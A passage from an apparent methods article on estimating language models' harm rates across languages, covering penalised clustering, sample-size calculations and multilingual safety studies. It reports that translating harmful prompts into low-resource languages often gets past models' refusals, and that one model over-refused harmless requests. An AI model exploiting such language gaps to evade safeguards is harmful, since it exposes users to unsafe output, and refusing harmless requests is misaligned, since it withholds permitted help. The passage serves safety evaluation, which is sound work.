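Ma and Huang prove for linear models that the gaps shrink to zero, but the final answer may be only a local minimum, where small changes make the total worse even though a better solution exists elsewhere. This can happen even with six languages. At λ = 0.05, the local minima for Gaikwad's table include one that groups all six languages together and one that separates English from the other five. The one that separates English has the lower total. But if the algorithm starts with all six together, each unit of log-odds that English moves away initially improves the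 fit by only about 0.08 and adds 0.25 in penalties, so the first small move makes the total worse. Gang and colleagues start from a fit with a very light penalty, which keeps the initial estimates apart. Running the algorithm from several starting points is a further check.

### Choosing the strength of the penalty

A stronger penalty gives fewer clusters. Gang and colleagues try a range of λ values and choose the one that minimises a modified Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds a charge for each cluster to a measure of misfit. For yes-or-no outcomes it is

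BIC(λ) = 2 × weighted average loss + log(*mp* + *q*) × (log *n*₀/*n*₀) × *Kp*,

where *n*₀ is the total number of observations, *p* is the number of coefficients that vary between clusters, *q* is the number of common coefficients, and *K* is the number of clusters found at that λ. The ordinary BIC lacks the factor log(*mp* + *q*), which makes extra clusters more expensive when there are many subgroups.

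For the six languages, with one coefficient each and 450 responses, multiplying the criterion by *n*₀ gives a penalty of log 6 × log 450 = 10.9 per cluster. The table compares five ways of grouping the languages. Misfit is minus twice the log-likelihood.

| Clusters | Misfit | Charge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All six together | 246.0 | 10.9 | 256.9 |
| English; the other five | 232.6 | 21.9 | 254.5 |
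| English and Tagalog; the other four | 238.9 | 21.9 | 260.8 |
| English; Tagalog; the other four | 231.8 | 32.8 | 264.6 |
| Six separate languages | 231.6 | 65.7 | 297.3 |

The grouping with the lowest total puts English alone and the other five languages together. English keeps its own rate of 0%, and each of the others gets the cluster's rate of 9.3% (35 of 375), with a 95% Wilson interval of 6.8% to 12.7%. This interval is less than half as wide as the one from Swahili's data alone, but the extra precision is valid only if the five languages have exactly the same rate. Separating all five reduces the misfit by only 1.0, which is too little to justify separating them.

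The choice between one cluster and two is close, and small changes reverse it:

- **One more unsafe response.** If English had 1 unsafe response instead of 0, separating it would improve the misfit by only 7.6, less than the charge of 10.9. The criterion would merge all six languages and estimate English at 8.0%, although its own rate was 1.3%. The ordinary BIC, with a charge of 6.1, would still keep English separate.
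- **One more coefficient.** If the contextual effect is common to all languages, separating English improves the misfit by 13.7 at a charge of 11.9. If each cluster has its own contextual effect, the improvement is the same but the charge rises to 30.4, and all six languages merge.
- **Cells instead of languages.** If the twelve cells are the subgroups, the best grouping puts the five non-English contextual cells in one cluster, at 19.2%, and everything else in another, at 3.4%. The English cells join the standard prompts in other languages.

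The last grouping does not use the table's structure, because the penalty treats two cells from the same language like any other two cells. An evaluator who wants separate language and domain effects has to build them into the model. These calculations also treat the responses as independent, although all six languages share the same prompts.

The invented seventh language shows a more serious problem. The method puts it with English because 0 unsafe responses in 5 fits English's 0% slightly better than the other cluster's 9.3%, by about 1 on the misfit scale. The combined cluster then has 0 unsafe responses in 80, with an upper limit of 4.6%, so the barely tested language looks as safe as English. But five safe responses in a row would also be common if its true rate were 10%. The number of prompts needed to avoid such mistakes depends mainly on how far apart the clusters are.

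### When the theory guarantees the right clusters

The standard of comparison is the oracle estimator, the estimate an evaluator would get if they already knew the true clusters. Let *b* be the smallest distance between the coefficients of any two clusters. Gang and colleagues prove that, under several conditions on the data and the model, if

*b* > *a*λ, λ → 0 and √*n*₀ × λ → ∞

as the number of subgroups grows, then the objective has a local minimum that equals the oracle estimator with probability approaching 1. For SCAD, *a* is γ, so the clusters must be more than 3λ apart, where the penalty is flat and does not pull them together. The other two conditions say that λ must shrink as data accumulate, but more slowly than the sampling error, so that it stays strong enough to merge subgroups that differ only by chance.

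The theorem also needs the sample sizes of all subgroups to be of the same order:

largest *n*ᵢ / smallest *n*ᵢ < *C*

for some constant *C*, however many subgroups there are. No single table can strictly violate this, since *C* can be any number. But the theorem doesn't cover an evaluation programme in which some languages stay at five prompts while others get hundreds, and those are the languages for which borrowing is most useful. With the seventh language, the ratio in the running example is already 15.

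A similar condition applies to each cluster's total sample. It excludes a cluster that always consists of a single language while the other clusters grow. English is such a cluster in the running example, so the theorem only weakly supports the part of the fit that matters most.

Even when all the conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only that the right grouping is among the local minima, and wrong groupings can be local minima too. Gang and colleagues conclude that the true clusters can be recovered with probability approaching 1, but that also requires the algorithm to find the right minimum, which they do not prove. They note that the theorem covers data in which the number of observations per subgroup stays bounded while the number of subgroups grows. The theorem can hold for such data even though ten yes-or-no results can't reliably show which cluster a subgroup belongs to, however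 many languages are tested, because it does not guarantee that the right grouping can be told apart from the wrong ones.

### Simulations with 100 subgroups

Gang and colleagues simulated 100 subgroups that belonged to three clusters and ran each experiment 1,000 times. To score the clusters, they used the adjusted Rand index, which looks at every pair of subgroups and checks whether the estimated and true groupings agree on keeping the pair together or apart. It then corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

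index = (agreement − expected agreement)/(maximum agreement − expected agreement).

A perfect match scores 1, and random assignment scores about 0.

| Outcome | Observations per subgroup | Index, weighted | Index, unweighted | Clusters found, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 10 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 3.76 |
| Yes or no | 30 | 0.84 | 0.63 | 3.92 |
| Yes or no | 50 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 3.20 |
| Linear | 10 | 0.99 | 0.94 | 3.40 |
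| Linear | 30 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 3.07 |
| Linear | 50 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 3.06 |

With ten observations, clustering was nearly perfect when the outcome was a continuous number but poor when it was yes or no. This may be because a yes-or-no outcome carries less information, but the two experiments also used different coefficients. Harm rates are based on yes-or-no outcomes. An evaluator with a graded severity score for each response might need fewer prompts to separate languages, if the judge's scores mean the same thing in every language.

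The estimated number of clusters is a poor guide to whether the clusters are right, because the method can produce a plausible number and still group the wrong languages together. For yes-or-no outcomes, the estimated number was slightly closer to the true three with 10 observations than with 30, even though the index was less than half as high with 10.

These results for yes-or-no outcomes probably overstate how well clustering would work for harm rates. Each simulated subgroup had an intercept and a slope, and the three clusters had rates of 27%, 62% and 88% at the midpoint of the explanatory variable, whereas in Gaikwad's table the rate is 0% for English and 9.3% for the other languages. All the simulated subgroups had the same expected sample size, so the experiments do not show what happens to one thinly tested subgroup among many well-tested ones.

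The weights helped because the simulated sampling was uneven. In two of the three clusters, a "yes" outcome was more likely to enter the sample, much as a search for failures turns up more unsafe responses than random testing would. Without weights, some of these sampling differences appeared as differences between subgroups.

The weights also changed the clusters in a real application. Gang and colleagues studied how rent rises with household income in 43 areas of Minnesota, using 2021 data from the American Community Survey, a US government survey. Each area had between 26 and 163 sampled households. The unweighted method found three clusters, while the weighted one found four, with 7, 7, 17 and 12 areas. Rent rose with income in all four, with coefficients from 0.20 to 0.57. The weighted method divided most of the areas in one unweighted cluster between two clusters with coefficients of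 0.20 and 0.40. Nobody knows the true clusters, so the application doesn't show that the four clusters are real.

### When members are similar but not equal

The homogeneity assumption is that members of a cluster have the same true coefficients. Languages are unlikely to satisfy it exactly. Hindi and Bengali may have similar harm rates, but there is no reason for them to be identical.

Gang and colleagues tested this by adding a random shift to each subgroup's intercept in the linear simulation. The three cluster intercepts were 1.5 apart. With shifts that had a standard deviation of 0.2 or less, the method still found about three clusters and scored at least 0.99. With a standard deviation of 0.4, more data made the clusters worse:

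| Observations per subgroup | Average number of clusters | Adjusted Rand index |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.5 | 0.98 |
| 30 | 10.4 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 11.1 | 0.50 |

The method found the three groups with ten observations because it could not yet detect the differences within them. When it had more observations, it detected those differences and split the groups into smaller ones. The additional clusters helped the weighted method estimate the subgroups' actual intercepts more accurately than the unweighted one, so they are not simply mistakes, but they divide continuous variation into artificial steps. If the number of clusters keeps rising as an evaluator adds prompts, the languages probably vary continuously, and partial pooling describes them better. Formal tests of the grouping can examine this more carefully.

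### Other ways to find the clusters

Penalising every pair takes a lot of computation when there are many subgroups. Ke, Fan and Wu (2013), in *Homogeneity in Regression*, reduce the computation with CARDS (clustering algorithm in regression via data-driven segmentation). It sorts the coefficients by a preliminary estimate and then penalises only the differences between neighbours, which means 251 terms for 252 cells instead of 31,626. The method recovers the true groups only if the preliminary order never puts a member of a higher group below a member of a lower one. This condition is hard to meet for subgroups with little data. The seventh language and English both have an observed rate of 0%, and if the sorting puts the seventh language first, English stands between it and the other five. No penalty term then links the seventh language directly to the languages it may resemble. A more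 advanced version puts coefficients with nearly equal estimates into the same segment and penalises all pairs within a segment and between neighbouring segments. It tolerates some errors in the order but needs more penalty terms.

Combinatorial fusion replaces the penalty with a strict limit on how many different values the coefficients can take. In *Supervised Homogeneity Fusion*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2022) criticise CARDS because its initial order can be unstable when effects are small. Their method, L₀-Fusion, searches for the best grouping with mixed integer optimisation, a technique for problems with yes-or-no choices. It took seconds for up to 100 coefficients. Because the solver looks for the best solution overall, it avoids the local minima of SCAD, but the evaluator still has to choose the number of groups. Wang and colleagues also define grouping sensitivity, the smallest increase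 in squared error per wrongly grouped coefficient, and prove that if it is too low, no method can reliably recover the groups. For the same reason, a better algorithm would not help with the seventh language. Moving it from one cluster to the other changes the misfit by only about 1, whereas merging English with the other five changes it by 13.3.

For a handful of languages, an evaluator can skip the optimisation and list every possible grouping. Six languages can be grouped in 203 ways. *Frequentist Identification of Effective Baskets via the Generalized Information Criteria* (Tanaka, Ohara and Hattori, 2026) does this for basket trials, which test one cancer drug on several types of cancer, often with few patients of each type. The method fits a common effect within each group of cancer types and chooses the grouping with the best information criterion. The paper shows that an earlier criterion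 added no penalty for a cancer type left in a group of its own, so it favoured splitting types apart. The replacement criterion removes this flaw and, in simulations, borrowed more information across cancer types. An evaluator should check for the same flaw before accepting a result that puts English in a group of its own.

All of these methods choose one grouping, even when another fits almost as well. Bayesian methods can average over groupings. *Bayesian Methods for Information Borrowing in Basket Trials* (Zhou and Ji, 2024) reviews two approaches. A mixture model gives each subgroup a probability of belonging to each cluster and borrows information only within clusters. Model averaging gives each possible grouping a probability and weights its estimates by that probability. A simple version for Gaikwad's table uses only two groupings, all six languages together or English alone, with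 equal prior probability. With a uniform prior on each cluster's rate, the data raise the probability of English alone to about 93%. The averaged estimate for English is 1.8%, compared with 0% from the clusters and 4.5% from partial pooling.

Averaging also avoids committing the seventh language to English's cluster. Suppose the evaluator keeps the other six languages in their two clusters and gives the seventh an equal prior chance of joining either. After five safe responses, it has a 61% chance of belonging with English and a 39% chance of belonging with the other five, and its estimated rate is 4.4%. A Dirichlet process, a common prior for clustering, makes a subgroup more likely to join a larger cluster and allows it to start a new one. With a standard setting, the chances become 23% for English's cluster, 73% for the other five's and 4% for a new cluster, and the estimate rises to 7.8%.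 The difference between the two estimates comes entirely from the prior, but readers can see from the probabilities that the language's cluster is uncertain.

A Dirichlet process tends to add small, unnecessary clusters as the number of subgroups grows. In *Mixture of Finite Mixtures Model for Basket Trial*, Geng and Hu (2020) put a prior on the number of clusters, which lets them estimate that number consistently. They then fit a hierarchical model using those clusters, to avoid excessive pooling when subgroups are not exchangeable. If Swahili shared a cluster with Hindi and Yoruba but not English, this model would pull its estimated harm rate toward theirs and not toward English's, without requiring the three rates to be equal.

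## How many prompts it takes to place a subgroup in a cluster

Clustering helps a sparsely tested language only if the language is assigned to the right cluster. With five prompts, the assignment is largely a matter of chance. An evaluator can work out in advance how many prompts would be enough, because the number depends mainly on how low the clusters' harm rates are and how much they differ.

### Telling 5% from 20%

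Suppose earlier tests have measured two clusters precisely, one with a harm rate of 5% and one with 20%, and a new language belongs to one of them. The evaluator runs *n* prompts, counts *x* unsafe responses and picks the cluster that makes this count more probable. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the result at 20% divided by its probability at 5%:

likelihood ratio = (0.20/0.05)ˣ × (0.80/0.95)ⁿ⁻ˣ.

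Each unsafe response multiplies the ratio by 4, and each safe one multiplies it by 0.84. The ratio is above 1 when

*x*/*n* > log(0.95/0.80)/[log(0.20/0.05) + log(0.95/0.80)] = 0.110,

so the language goes into the high-risk cluster if more than 11% of its responses are unsafe. If the two clusters are equally likely beforehand, no other rule makes fewer errors on average, a classical result that Pensia, Jog and Loh (2024), in *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, take as their starting point. The binomial distribution gives the error rates:

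| Prompts | Unsafe responses needed for the high-risk cluster | High-risk language placed in the low-risk cluster | Low-risk language placed in the high-risk cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 33% | 23% |
| 10 | 2 | 38% | 9% |
| 30 | 4 | 12% | 6% |
| 50 | 6 | 5% | 4% |
| 100 | 12 | 1% | 0.4% |

Going from 5 to 10 prompts makes the rule miss more high-risk languages, because it now requires two unsafe responses instead of one. The average of the two error rates still falls, from 28% to 23%.

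The rule gives both mistakes equal weight, but for safety it is usually worse to classify a high-risk language as low-risk. If the evaluator counts that mistake as twice as bad as the reverse, three unsafe responses in 30 are enough to place a language in the high-risk cluster. This lowers the share of high-risk languages that are misclassified from 12% to 4%, but raises the share of low-risk languages that are misclassified from 6% to 19%.

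More prompts don't help if the judge is much worse in the new language. If it catches only half of the unsafe responses, as it did for Japanese in the joint exercise, and never flags a safe one, a true rate of 20% looks like 10%, just below the cut-off. The rule then puts the language in the low-risk cluster 70% of the time with 100 prompts, and almost always with thousands.

### Prompts needed for a 5% error

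With enough prompts, the observed share of unsafe responses is roughly normal. To keep both errors at 5%, the cut-off has to be 1.645 standard deviations above the lower rate *p*₁ and 1.645 below the higher rate *p*₂. Both conditions hold when

*n* = 1.645² × [√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) + √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))]²/(*p*₂ − *p*₁)².

| Cluster rates | Prompts needed | Expected unsafe responses at the lower rate | Expected unsafe responses at the higher rate |
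|---|---|---|---|
| 5% and 20% | 46 | 2 | 9 |
| 5% and 10% | 290 | 15 | 29 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,550 | 16 | 31 |

The smallest of these numbers, 46 prompts, is slightly too low. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) advise against normal approximations with fewer than a few hundred data points because they usually understate uncertainty. An exact binomial calculation for distinguishing a 5% rate from a 20% rate gives 50 prompts. The error also doesn't fall steadily as prompts are added. At 55 prompts, six unsafe responses no longer qualify a language for the high-risk cluster, and the share of high-risk languages missed rises again to 5.8%.

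All these numbers assume independent prompts, so a design effect of 2 doubles them.

A shortcut comes from the Hellinger divergence, which measures how different two distributions are. For two harm rates it is

*h*² = 1 − √(*p*₁*p*₂) − √((1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂)).

Pensia and colleagues note that when clusters are equally likely, the required sample size grows in proportion to 1/*h*². In all three rows above, the number of prompts is between 1.30 and 1.35 times 1/*h*².

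### Why rare harms need so much data

If a language's harm rate is *p*, one prompt provides *p*(1 − *p*) of information about its log-odds, and the standard deviation of the estimated log-odds after *n* prompts is about 1/√(*np*(1 − *p*)). The information per prompt is 0.25 at a harm rate of 50%, 0.09 at 10% and 0.0099 at 1%, so one prompt at 50% provides about as much information as 25 prompts at 1%.

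For clusters that are *d* apart in log-odds, the sample-size formula becomes approximately

*n* = 10.8/(*d*² × *p*(1 − *p*)),

with *p* between the two rates. Rates of 1% and 2% are 0.70 apart, and so are rates of 41.3% and 58.7%. The evaluator needs about 1,550 prompts to tell the first two apart but only 87 for the others.

Published simulations are therefore a poor guide to sample size. By the same formula, fewer than 30 prompts are enough to tell neighbouring clusters apart in the simulations by Gang and colleagues, but distinguishing clusters with harm rates of 1% and 2% takes more than 50 times as many.

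The last two rows of the table require very different numbers of prompts but nearly the same number of unsafe responses, about 15 at the lower rate and 30 at the higher. Wang (2020), in *Logistic Regression for Massive Data with Rare Events*, proves more generally that as events become rarer, the precision of the coefficients depends on the number of events rather than the total number of observations. *Nonuniform Negative Sampling and Log Odds Correction with Rare Events Data* (2021) extends this result beyond linear models. Wang also shows that an analyst can discard most of the non-events with almost no loss of precision, as long as those that remain still far outnumber the events. This saves computing time but doesn't reduce the amount of testing, because the model must answer and the judge must label the responses before anyone knows which are safe.

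Having few events also limits how many coefficients a model can have. *When Bayes goes bad* (2026) explains that logistic regression on small samples of rare events tends to predict probabilities that are too low, and cites a rule of thumb of 10 to 20 events per coefficient. By that rule, the 35 unsafe responses in Gaikwad's table support between one and three coefficients. That limit allows for two clusters but not six separate languages.

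### Five safe responses

The invented seventh language had 0 unsafe responses in 5. If English's true rate is 0.5% and the other five languages' rate is 9.3%, five safe responses have a probability of 0.98 in English's cluster and 0.61 in the other. The result is only 1.6 times as likely in English's cluster, but under a hard assignment, which gives the language a single cluster's rate, the estimate is 0.5%. If one of the five responses had been unsafe, the estimate would have been 9.3%.

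Averaging over memberships avoids this jump. Let π be the share of languages that the evaluator expects, before testing, to belong to the 9.3% cluster. After five safe responses,

probability of the 9.3% cluster = 0.61π/[0.61π + 0.98(1 − π)],

and the estimate weights the two clusters' rates by their probabilities. The table gives the estimate for several results.

| Prior share of the 9.3% cluster, π | 0 of 5 unsafe | 1 of 5 unsafe | 0 of 30 unsafe | 0 of 75 unsafe |
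|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1% | 5.7% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| 50% | 3.9% | 8.7% | 1.0% | 0.5% |
| 83% (five in six) | 7.2% | 9.2% | 2.6% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 8.7% | 9.3% | 5.3% | 0.7% |

(The averages of 4.4% and 7.8% in the previous section were higher mainly because they allowed for uncertainty in the clusters' own rates.)

With five safe responses, the estimate ranges from 1.1% to 8.7% depending on the prior share. Partial pooling's estimate of 7.4% falls within that range, so it doesn't show which prior is right. After 75 safe responses, the prior hardly changes the estimate.

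The prior also affects how many prompts each conclusion needs. Pensia and colleagues show this with one distribution that never produces the event and another that sometimes does. Their example can be applied to two clusters with harm rates of 0% and 9.3%. If only one language in 20 belongs to the 0% cluster, always guessing the 9.3% cluster is wrong 5% of the time. Cutting that error to 0.5% takes 54 prompts, because it takes a long run of safe responses to outweigh the prior. If only one language in 20 belongs to the 9.3% cluster instead, reaching the same 0.5% error takes 24 prompts.

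The obvious choice for π is five in six, the share in Gaikwad's table. This choice assumes that the new language is like a random draw from the languages tested so far, and it applies only to this model. Al Sahili and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B refused too few harmful requests outside English, whereas the main problem with Qwen2.5-7B was that it refused harmless ones in all 11 target languages, so an evaluator shouldn't use one model's share as the prior for the other.

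### Keeping every plausible cluster

An evaluator who doesn't trust any prior can instead list the clusters that the data have not ruled out. Economists developed this approach for panel data, which follow the same units over time. Dzemski and Okui (2018), in *Confidence Set for Group Membership*, point out that clustering should classify units almost perfectly in theory, but in their simulations the probability of finding the true grouping was sometimes close to zero. They test each unit against each group and keep the groups that the test does not reject.

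The seventh language's five safe responses are consistent with both clusters, since that result is quite likely even at a harm rate of 9.3%. Excluding the 9.3% cluster at the 5% level would take 31 safe responses in a row.

Nishi and Okui (2026), in *Inference methods for unit-specific coefficients in panel data models*, combine the intervals of all the clusters on such a list to get an interval for the individual unit. The seventh language's harm rate would then be either 0–4.9% or 6.8–12.7%. If we allow a 5% error for the membership test and another 5% for the cluster intervals, the combined interval should contain the true rate at least 90% of the time. In their simulations, intervals that ignored uncertainty about membership contained the true value far too rarely for noisy units.

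They also estimated how minimum wages affect restaurant employment in the 50 US states and the District of Columbia, using four groups. Even with 66 quarters of data, 22 of the 51 could belong to more than one group. Job losses in Colorado, Nebraska, South Dakota and Utah appeared significant, but no longer did once the analysis allowed for uncertain group membership.

A cluster's estimated harm rate can be accurate even when some subgroups have been assigned to it by mistake. *Convergence rate of estimators of clustered panel models with misclassification* (2020) proves that, under certain conditions, estimates of group coefficients converge as fast as they would if the grouping were known, even though noisy units remain misclassified. So a precise rate for the five-language cluster is no evidence that the seventh language belongs there.

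### What the penalty does with no data

A language that nobody has tested adds nothing to the loss in the fusion objective. Its coefficient β appears only in the penalties that compare it with the *M* tested languages. If cluster *k* has *m*ₖ languages that share the coefficient αₖ, the cost of choosing β is

cost(β) = sum over clusters of *m*ₖ × penalty(|β − αₖ|, λ).

The slope of the SCAD penalty never increases as the difference grows. Between two neighbouring cluster values, the cost is therefore a concave curve, which is lowest at one of its ends. Moving out past the last cluster on either side never lowers the cost. The lowest cost is therefore at one of the cluster values. If the clusters are more than 3λ apart, every language outside the chosen cluster adds the flat penalty of 2λ², and those inside add nothing:

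cost of joining cluster *k* = 2λ²(*M* − *m*ₖ).

This is lowest for the cluster with the most languages. In Gaikwad's table, joining the five non-English languages costs 2λ² and joining English costs 10λ², so an untested language gets a harm rate of 9.3%. (The smaller cluster is still a local minimum, and the algorithm can stop there if the language starts nearby.)

This default is cautious in Gaikwad's table only because five of the six languages are in the riskier cluster. Suppose an evaluator finds harm rates of 2% in 12 well-resourced languages and 15% in 8 low-resource ones. The majority rule would then assign an untested low-resource language the 2% rate, with the narrow interval of a well-tested cluster. Most benchmarks favour well-resourced languages, so the rule will often make untested languages look safer than they are. Evaluators should leave untested languages out of the clustering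 and report any figure for them as a prediction based on a stated prior.

### When side information can decide

Known traits of a language can improve on the majority rule. In the example with clusters at 5% and 20%, suppose that 80% of the high-risk languages have very little text online, compared with 20% of the low-risk ones. Knowing that a language has little text online then quadruples the odds that it belongs to the high-risk cluster. One unsafe response has the same effect, and about eight safe responses would cancel it. Such a trait can determine the placement when the evaluator has no prompts or only a handful, but the responses to 50 prompts would usually outweigh it.

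A trait this reliable is hard to find. The evaluator has to estimate the 80% and 20% from languages whose clusters are already known for the same model. One cluster in Gaikwad's table contains only English, so any trait unique to English would seem to predict membership perfectly.

Training-data share has the most support from safety tests. *TukaBench* (2026), a set of jailbreak prompts in African languages, found that among Latin-script languages, attacks generally succeeded less often in those with more resources. Amharic, which has its own script, drew many more off-target answers than Hausa, which has similar resources, but attacks in Amharic did not succeed more often. A trait such as script can therefore predict poor comprehension without predicting harm.

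*LSR* (2026) also reports that safety rises with a language's share of the training data. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With 14 prompts per language, neighbouring African languages differ by about one response. By the sample-size formula, 14 prompts are enough to separate English from the other languages, but separating Yoruba from Igala, the two African languages furthest apart, would take about 64. The ranking is weak evidence that training data affects safety among the four African languages.

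The evidence on family and script is inconsistent, and much of it concerns abilities other than safety:

- **Translation:** *Language Unalignability* (2026) reports a test of 204 languages in which family and resource level predicted translation quality but script did not. The test used only ten sentences per language.
- **Recall of facts:** In *Large Reasoning Models Struggle to Transfer Parametric Knowledge Across Scripts* (2026), models were 12 to 13 points more likely to answer correctly if the question's language shared a script with the language of the source. A shared family made no significant difference.

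*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* found that neither trait consistently predicted safety. Zhang and colleagues' results for the Grok models show that even resource level can predict safety in the wrong direction.

*Multilingual GSM-Symbolic* suggests why traits often predict poorly for a particular model. It tested mathematical ability in 15 languages, and its statistical model explained 92% of the variation between languages. But it explained only 23% of the variation in how individual AI models departed from that pattern, and cluster membership depends on those departures too. Its predictions of accuracy in an unseen language were off by 6.0 points. An error of that size in a harm rate would exceed the 5-point gap between clusters at 5% and 10%. Adding results from ten question templates in the new language cut the error to 4.2 points.

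## Check whether languages and domains form real groups

Clustering depends on the homogeneity assumption, so an evaluator needs to check which languages belong together. Two obvious ways to group them are by family and by resource tier (how much digital text exists in each language). Recent studies find that such groups differ on average, but that languages within the same group also differ widely.

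### Grouping by family

Migone (2026), in *Global Security Blind Spots*, tested ten widely used language models in English and 78 low-resource languages. Migone measured how often each model gave unsafe answers to translations of prompts it had answered safely in English. The mean rates ranged from 21.9% to 44.4%. The risk was greatest in certain language families, and the models broadly shared this pattern.

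*The Hidden Flaw in LLM Safety* (2025), by the data company Welo Data, is an earlier account of what appears to be the same project. It reports that the odds of an unsafe response were 60–90% higher in Nilo-Saharan and Niger-Congo languages than in low-resource Indo-European ones. If the Indo-European rate were 30%, the rates in the other two families would be 41–45%.

Agreement between the models is weaker evidence because they all received the same translations, so a batch of broken translations in one family could have affected all ten. Migone warns that the shared ordering of families can't be separated from this problem. The ordering also varied between models, and that variation stayed significant under every control. Comparisons between the models were fragile, and nine of the ten changed rank when Migone switched between three ways of conditioning on English safety on the same responses.

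A difference between family averages also doesn't show that the members of a family are alike. In Gaikwad's table, the two Niger-Congo languages, Swahili and Yoruba, had a combined 15 unsafe responses in 150, and so did the two Indo-European languages, Hindi and Bengali. The 95% interval for the odds ratio is about 0.5 to 2.1, so the table is compatible with both no family effect and the effect Welo Data reports.

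### Grouping by resource tier

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* measured how often three models refused 572 harmful prompts in each of 23 languages. Refusal averaged 87.9% in high-resource languages, 78.9% in medium-resource ones and 43.9% in low-resource ones. Tier therefore helps to predict refusal, but the six low-resource languages were far from equal:

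| Language | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 22.9% | 86.2% | 38.6% |
| Amharic | 4.4% | 72.7% | 9.8% |
| Burmese | 29.5% | 54.9% | 40.2% |
| Khmer | 31.1% | 74.3% | 44.8% |
| Sinhala | 41.4% | 67.0% | 40.9% |
| Yoruba | 43.5% | 66.6% | 20.8% |

Qwen refused almost twice as often in Yoruba as in Swahili, while Llama did the reverse. Both differences exceed six standard errors, so grouping these two languages by family or tier doesn't produce a homogeneous cluster. Qwen's higher refusal rate in Yoruba isn't good evidence of safety, because Qwen also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in that language.

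A higher-resource language can even have a higher harm rate than a lower-resource one. On the WildGuard set of harmful prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues found that Llama-3.3-70B had a harm rate of 12.2% in Chinese and 5.0% in Amharic. Grouping by language family fitted Apertus-70B better than Llama-3.3-70B. Apertus-70B had rates of 16–21% in Bulgarian, Croatian and Czech, all Slavic languages, compared with 11–12% in Danish and Dutch. Llama-3.3-70B's rates in the three Slavic languages ranged from 1.7% to 6.0%, overlapping with its rates in Danish and Dutch. Some of the rates cover only part of the test. For example, Apertus-70B got stuck repeating itself on most Amharic prompts, so its Amharic rate comes only from the remaining prompts, which are unrepresentative.

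### Recognising harm or acting on it

Grouping low-resource languages together would be more convincing if models failed in all of them for the same reason. A model may fail to detect that a request is harmful, or it may detect the harm and answer anyway. Researchers try to distinguish these two failures by reading a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt.

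*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* favours the second explanation. The study used high-resource languages to find a direction in the model's activations along which harmful prompts score higher than harmless ones. This score also separated harmful from harmless prompts in low-resource languages, usually with an AUC above 0.85, even where the model seldom refused. But harmful prompts scored lower in those languages, so fewer reached the level associated with refusal. A correction calibrated with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples per language widened the average gap between refusal rates on harmful and harmless prompts from 34 to 54.5 points.

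Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that this test was too easy because its harmless prompts looked nothing like the harmful ones. They trained a classifier on English activations and applied it to nine other languages. With unrelated harmless prompts, the AUC on Qwen2.5-7B was at least 0.977 in every language. With harmless prompts worded like harmful ones, it was still 0.99 in French but fell to 0.79 in Swahili and Telugu and 0.56 in Amharic, which is close to guessing. The AUC fell by an average of 0.02 in high-resource languages, 0.04 in medium-resource ones and 0.28 in low-resource ones, and a second model gave similar results. The harmful prompts in the two tests also came from different collections, so the change in harmless prompts may not account for the whole drop.

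The findings conflict less than the titles suggest, since a weak internal signal can be enough to separate easy cases. The cause may also depend on the model. In the first study, the models still answered some harmful prompts after the correction. The study's classifier had mislabelled 94% of these prompts as harmless for Gemma, but only 32% for Qwen. In most of Qwen's failures, the classifier detected the harm but the correction still didn't produce a refusal.

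Neither study supports treating the low-resource tier as one cluster. In the harder test, Amharic's AUC was below those of Swahili and Telugu, and its interval didn't overlap with theirs. The tier label may also be a proxy for another factor, such as tokenizer fertility. Balani and Panda found that tier still predicted the drop after they controlled for translation quality. When they also added fertility, neither tier nor fertility was significant, and nine languages are too few to separate the two.

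*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* compared how harmful prompts shift models' activations in English and in four African languages. In most cases, less than 10% of the English shift carried over to the African languages. The main exception was Swahili, at 27% in Llama, but it was negative in Mistral and Qwen2.5. Twi, which belongs to the same language family as Swahili, was at only 6% in Llama.

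Family, tier and fertility therefore work better as predictors in a regression that still lets each language differ. An evaluator who wants to use any of them to define clusters needs evidence from the model under test.

### Equal averages, different coefficients

Swahili and Bengali both had 8 unsafe responses in 75, so a model that clusters languages by their overall rates would treat them as identical. Swahili's unsafe responses came from 2 standard prompts and 6 contextual ones, while Bengali's came from 4 of each. The contextual coefficient is 2.03 for Swahili and 0.78 for Bengali.

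If these were the true coefficients, the two languages' average rates would match only because the test has two standard prompts for every contextual one. With nine contextual prompts for every standard one, Swahili's rate would be 22% and Bengali's 15%. The difference between the coefficients has a standard error of 1.14, so it could easily be chance, but an evaluator who compares only the averages would not see it.

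Domains with similar harm rates in one language can also differ in another. Welo Data found that hate and self-harm had the lowest unsafe rates in English, but in some cases their rates in low-resource languages were four to five times as high. Domains grouped by their English results may therefore not belong together in other languages.

Equal harm rates can also have different causes. *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026) tested six models in Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Where a model understood little, its apparent safety came mostly from failing to engage with the request. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) checked for this by labelling refusals separately from statements that the model couldn't understand the language. Its four closed-weight models refused in all 426 audited responses in Lao and Haitian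 Creole, so their low harm rates there reflected refusal rather than failure to understand.

The same study tested models that could call software tools. Qwen-3.5-27B gave no harmful responses in any of seven languages when it answered without a tool, so the languages would form a perfectly homogeneous cluster on those answers. All its harmful responses came after it had called a tool. Gemma-4-31B's harm rate for direct answers ranged from 1.7% to 24.5% across languages and was highest in Igbo.

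### Test for differences within a cluster

The first check is a heterogeneity test, which asks whether the members of a cluster differ by more than chance would explain. With *n* prompts per subgroup, it computes

Q = sum over subgroups of (own rate − pooled rate)² / [pooled rate × (1 − pooled rate)/*n*].

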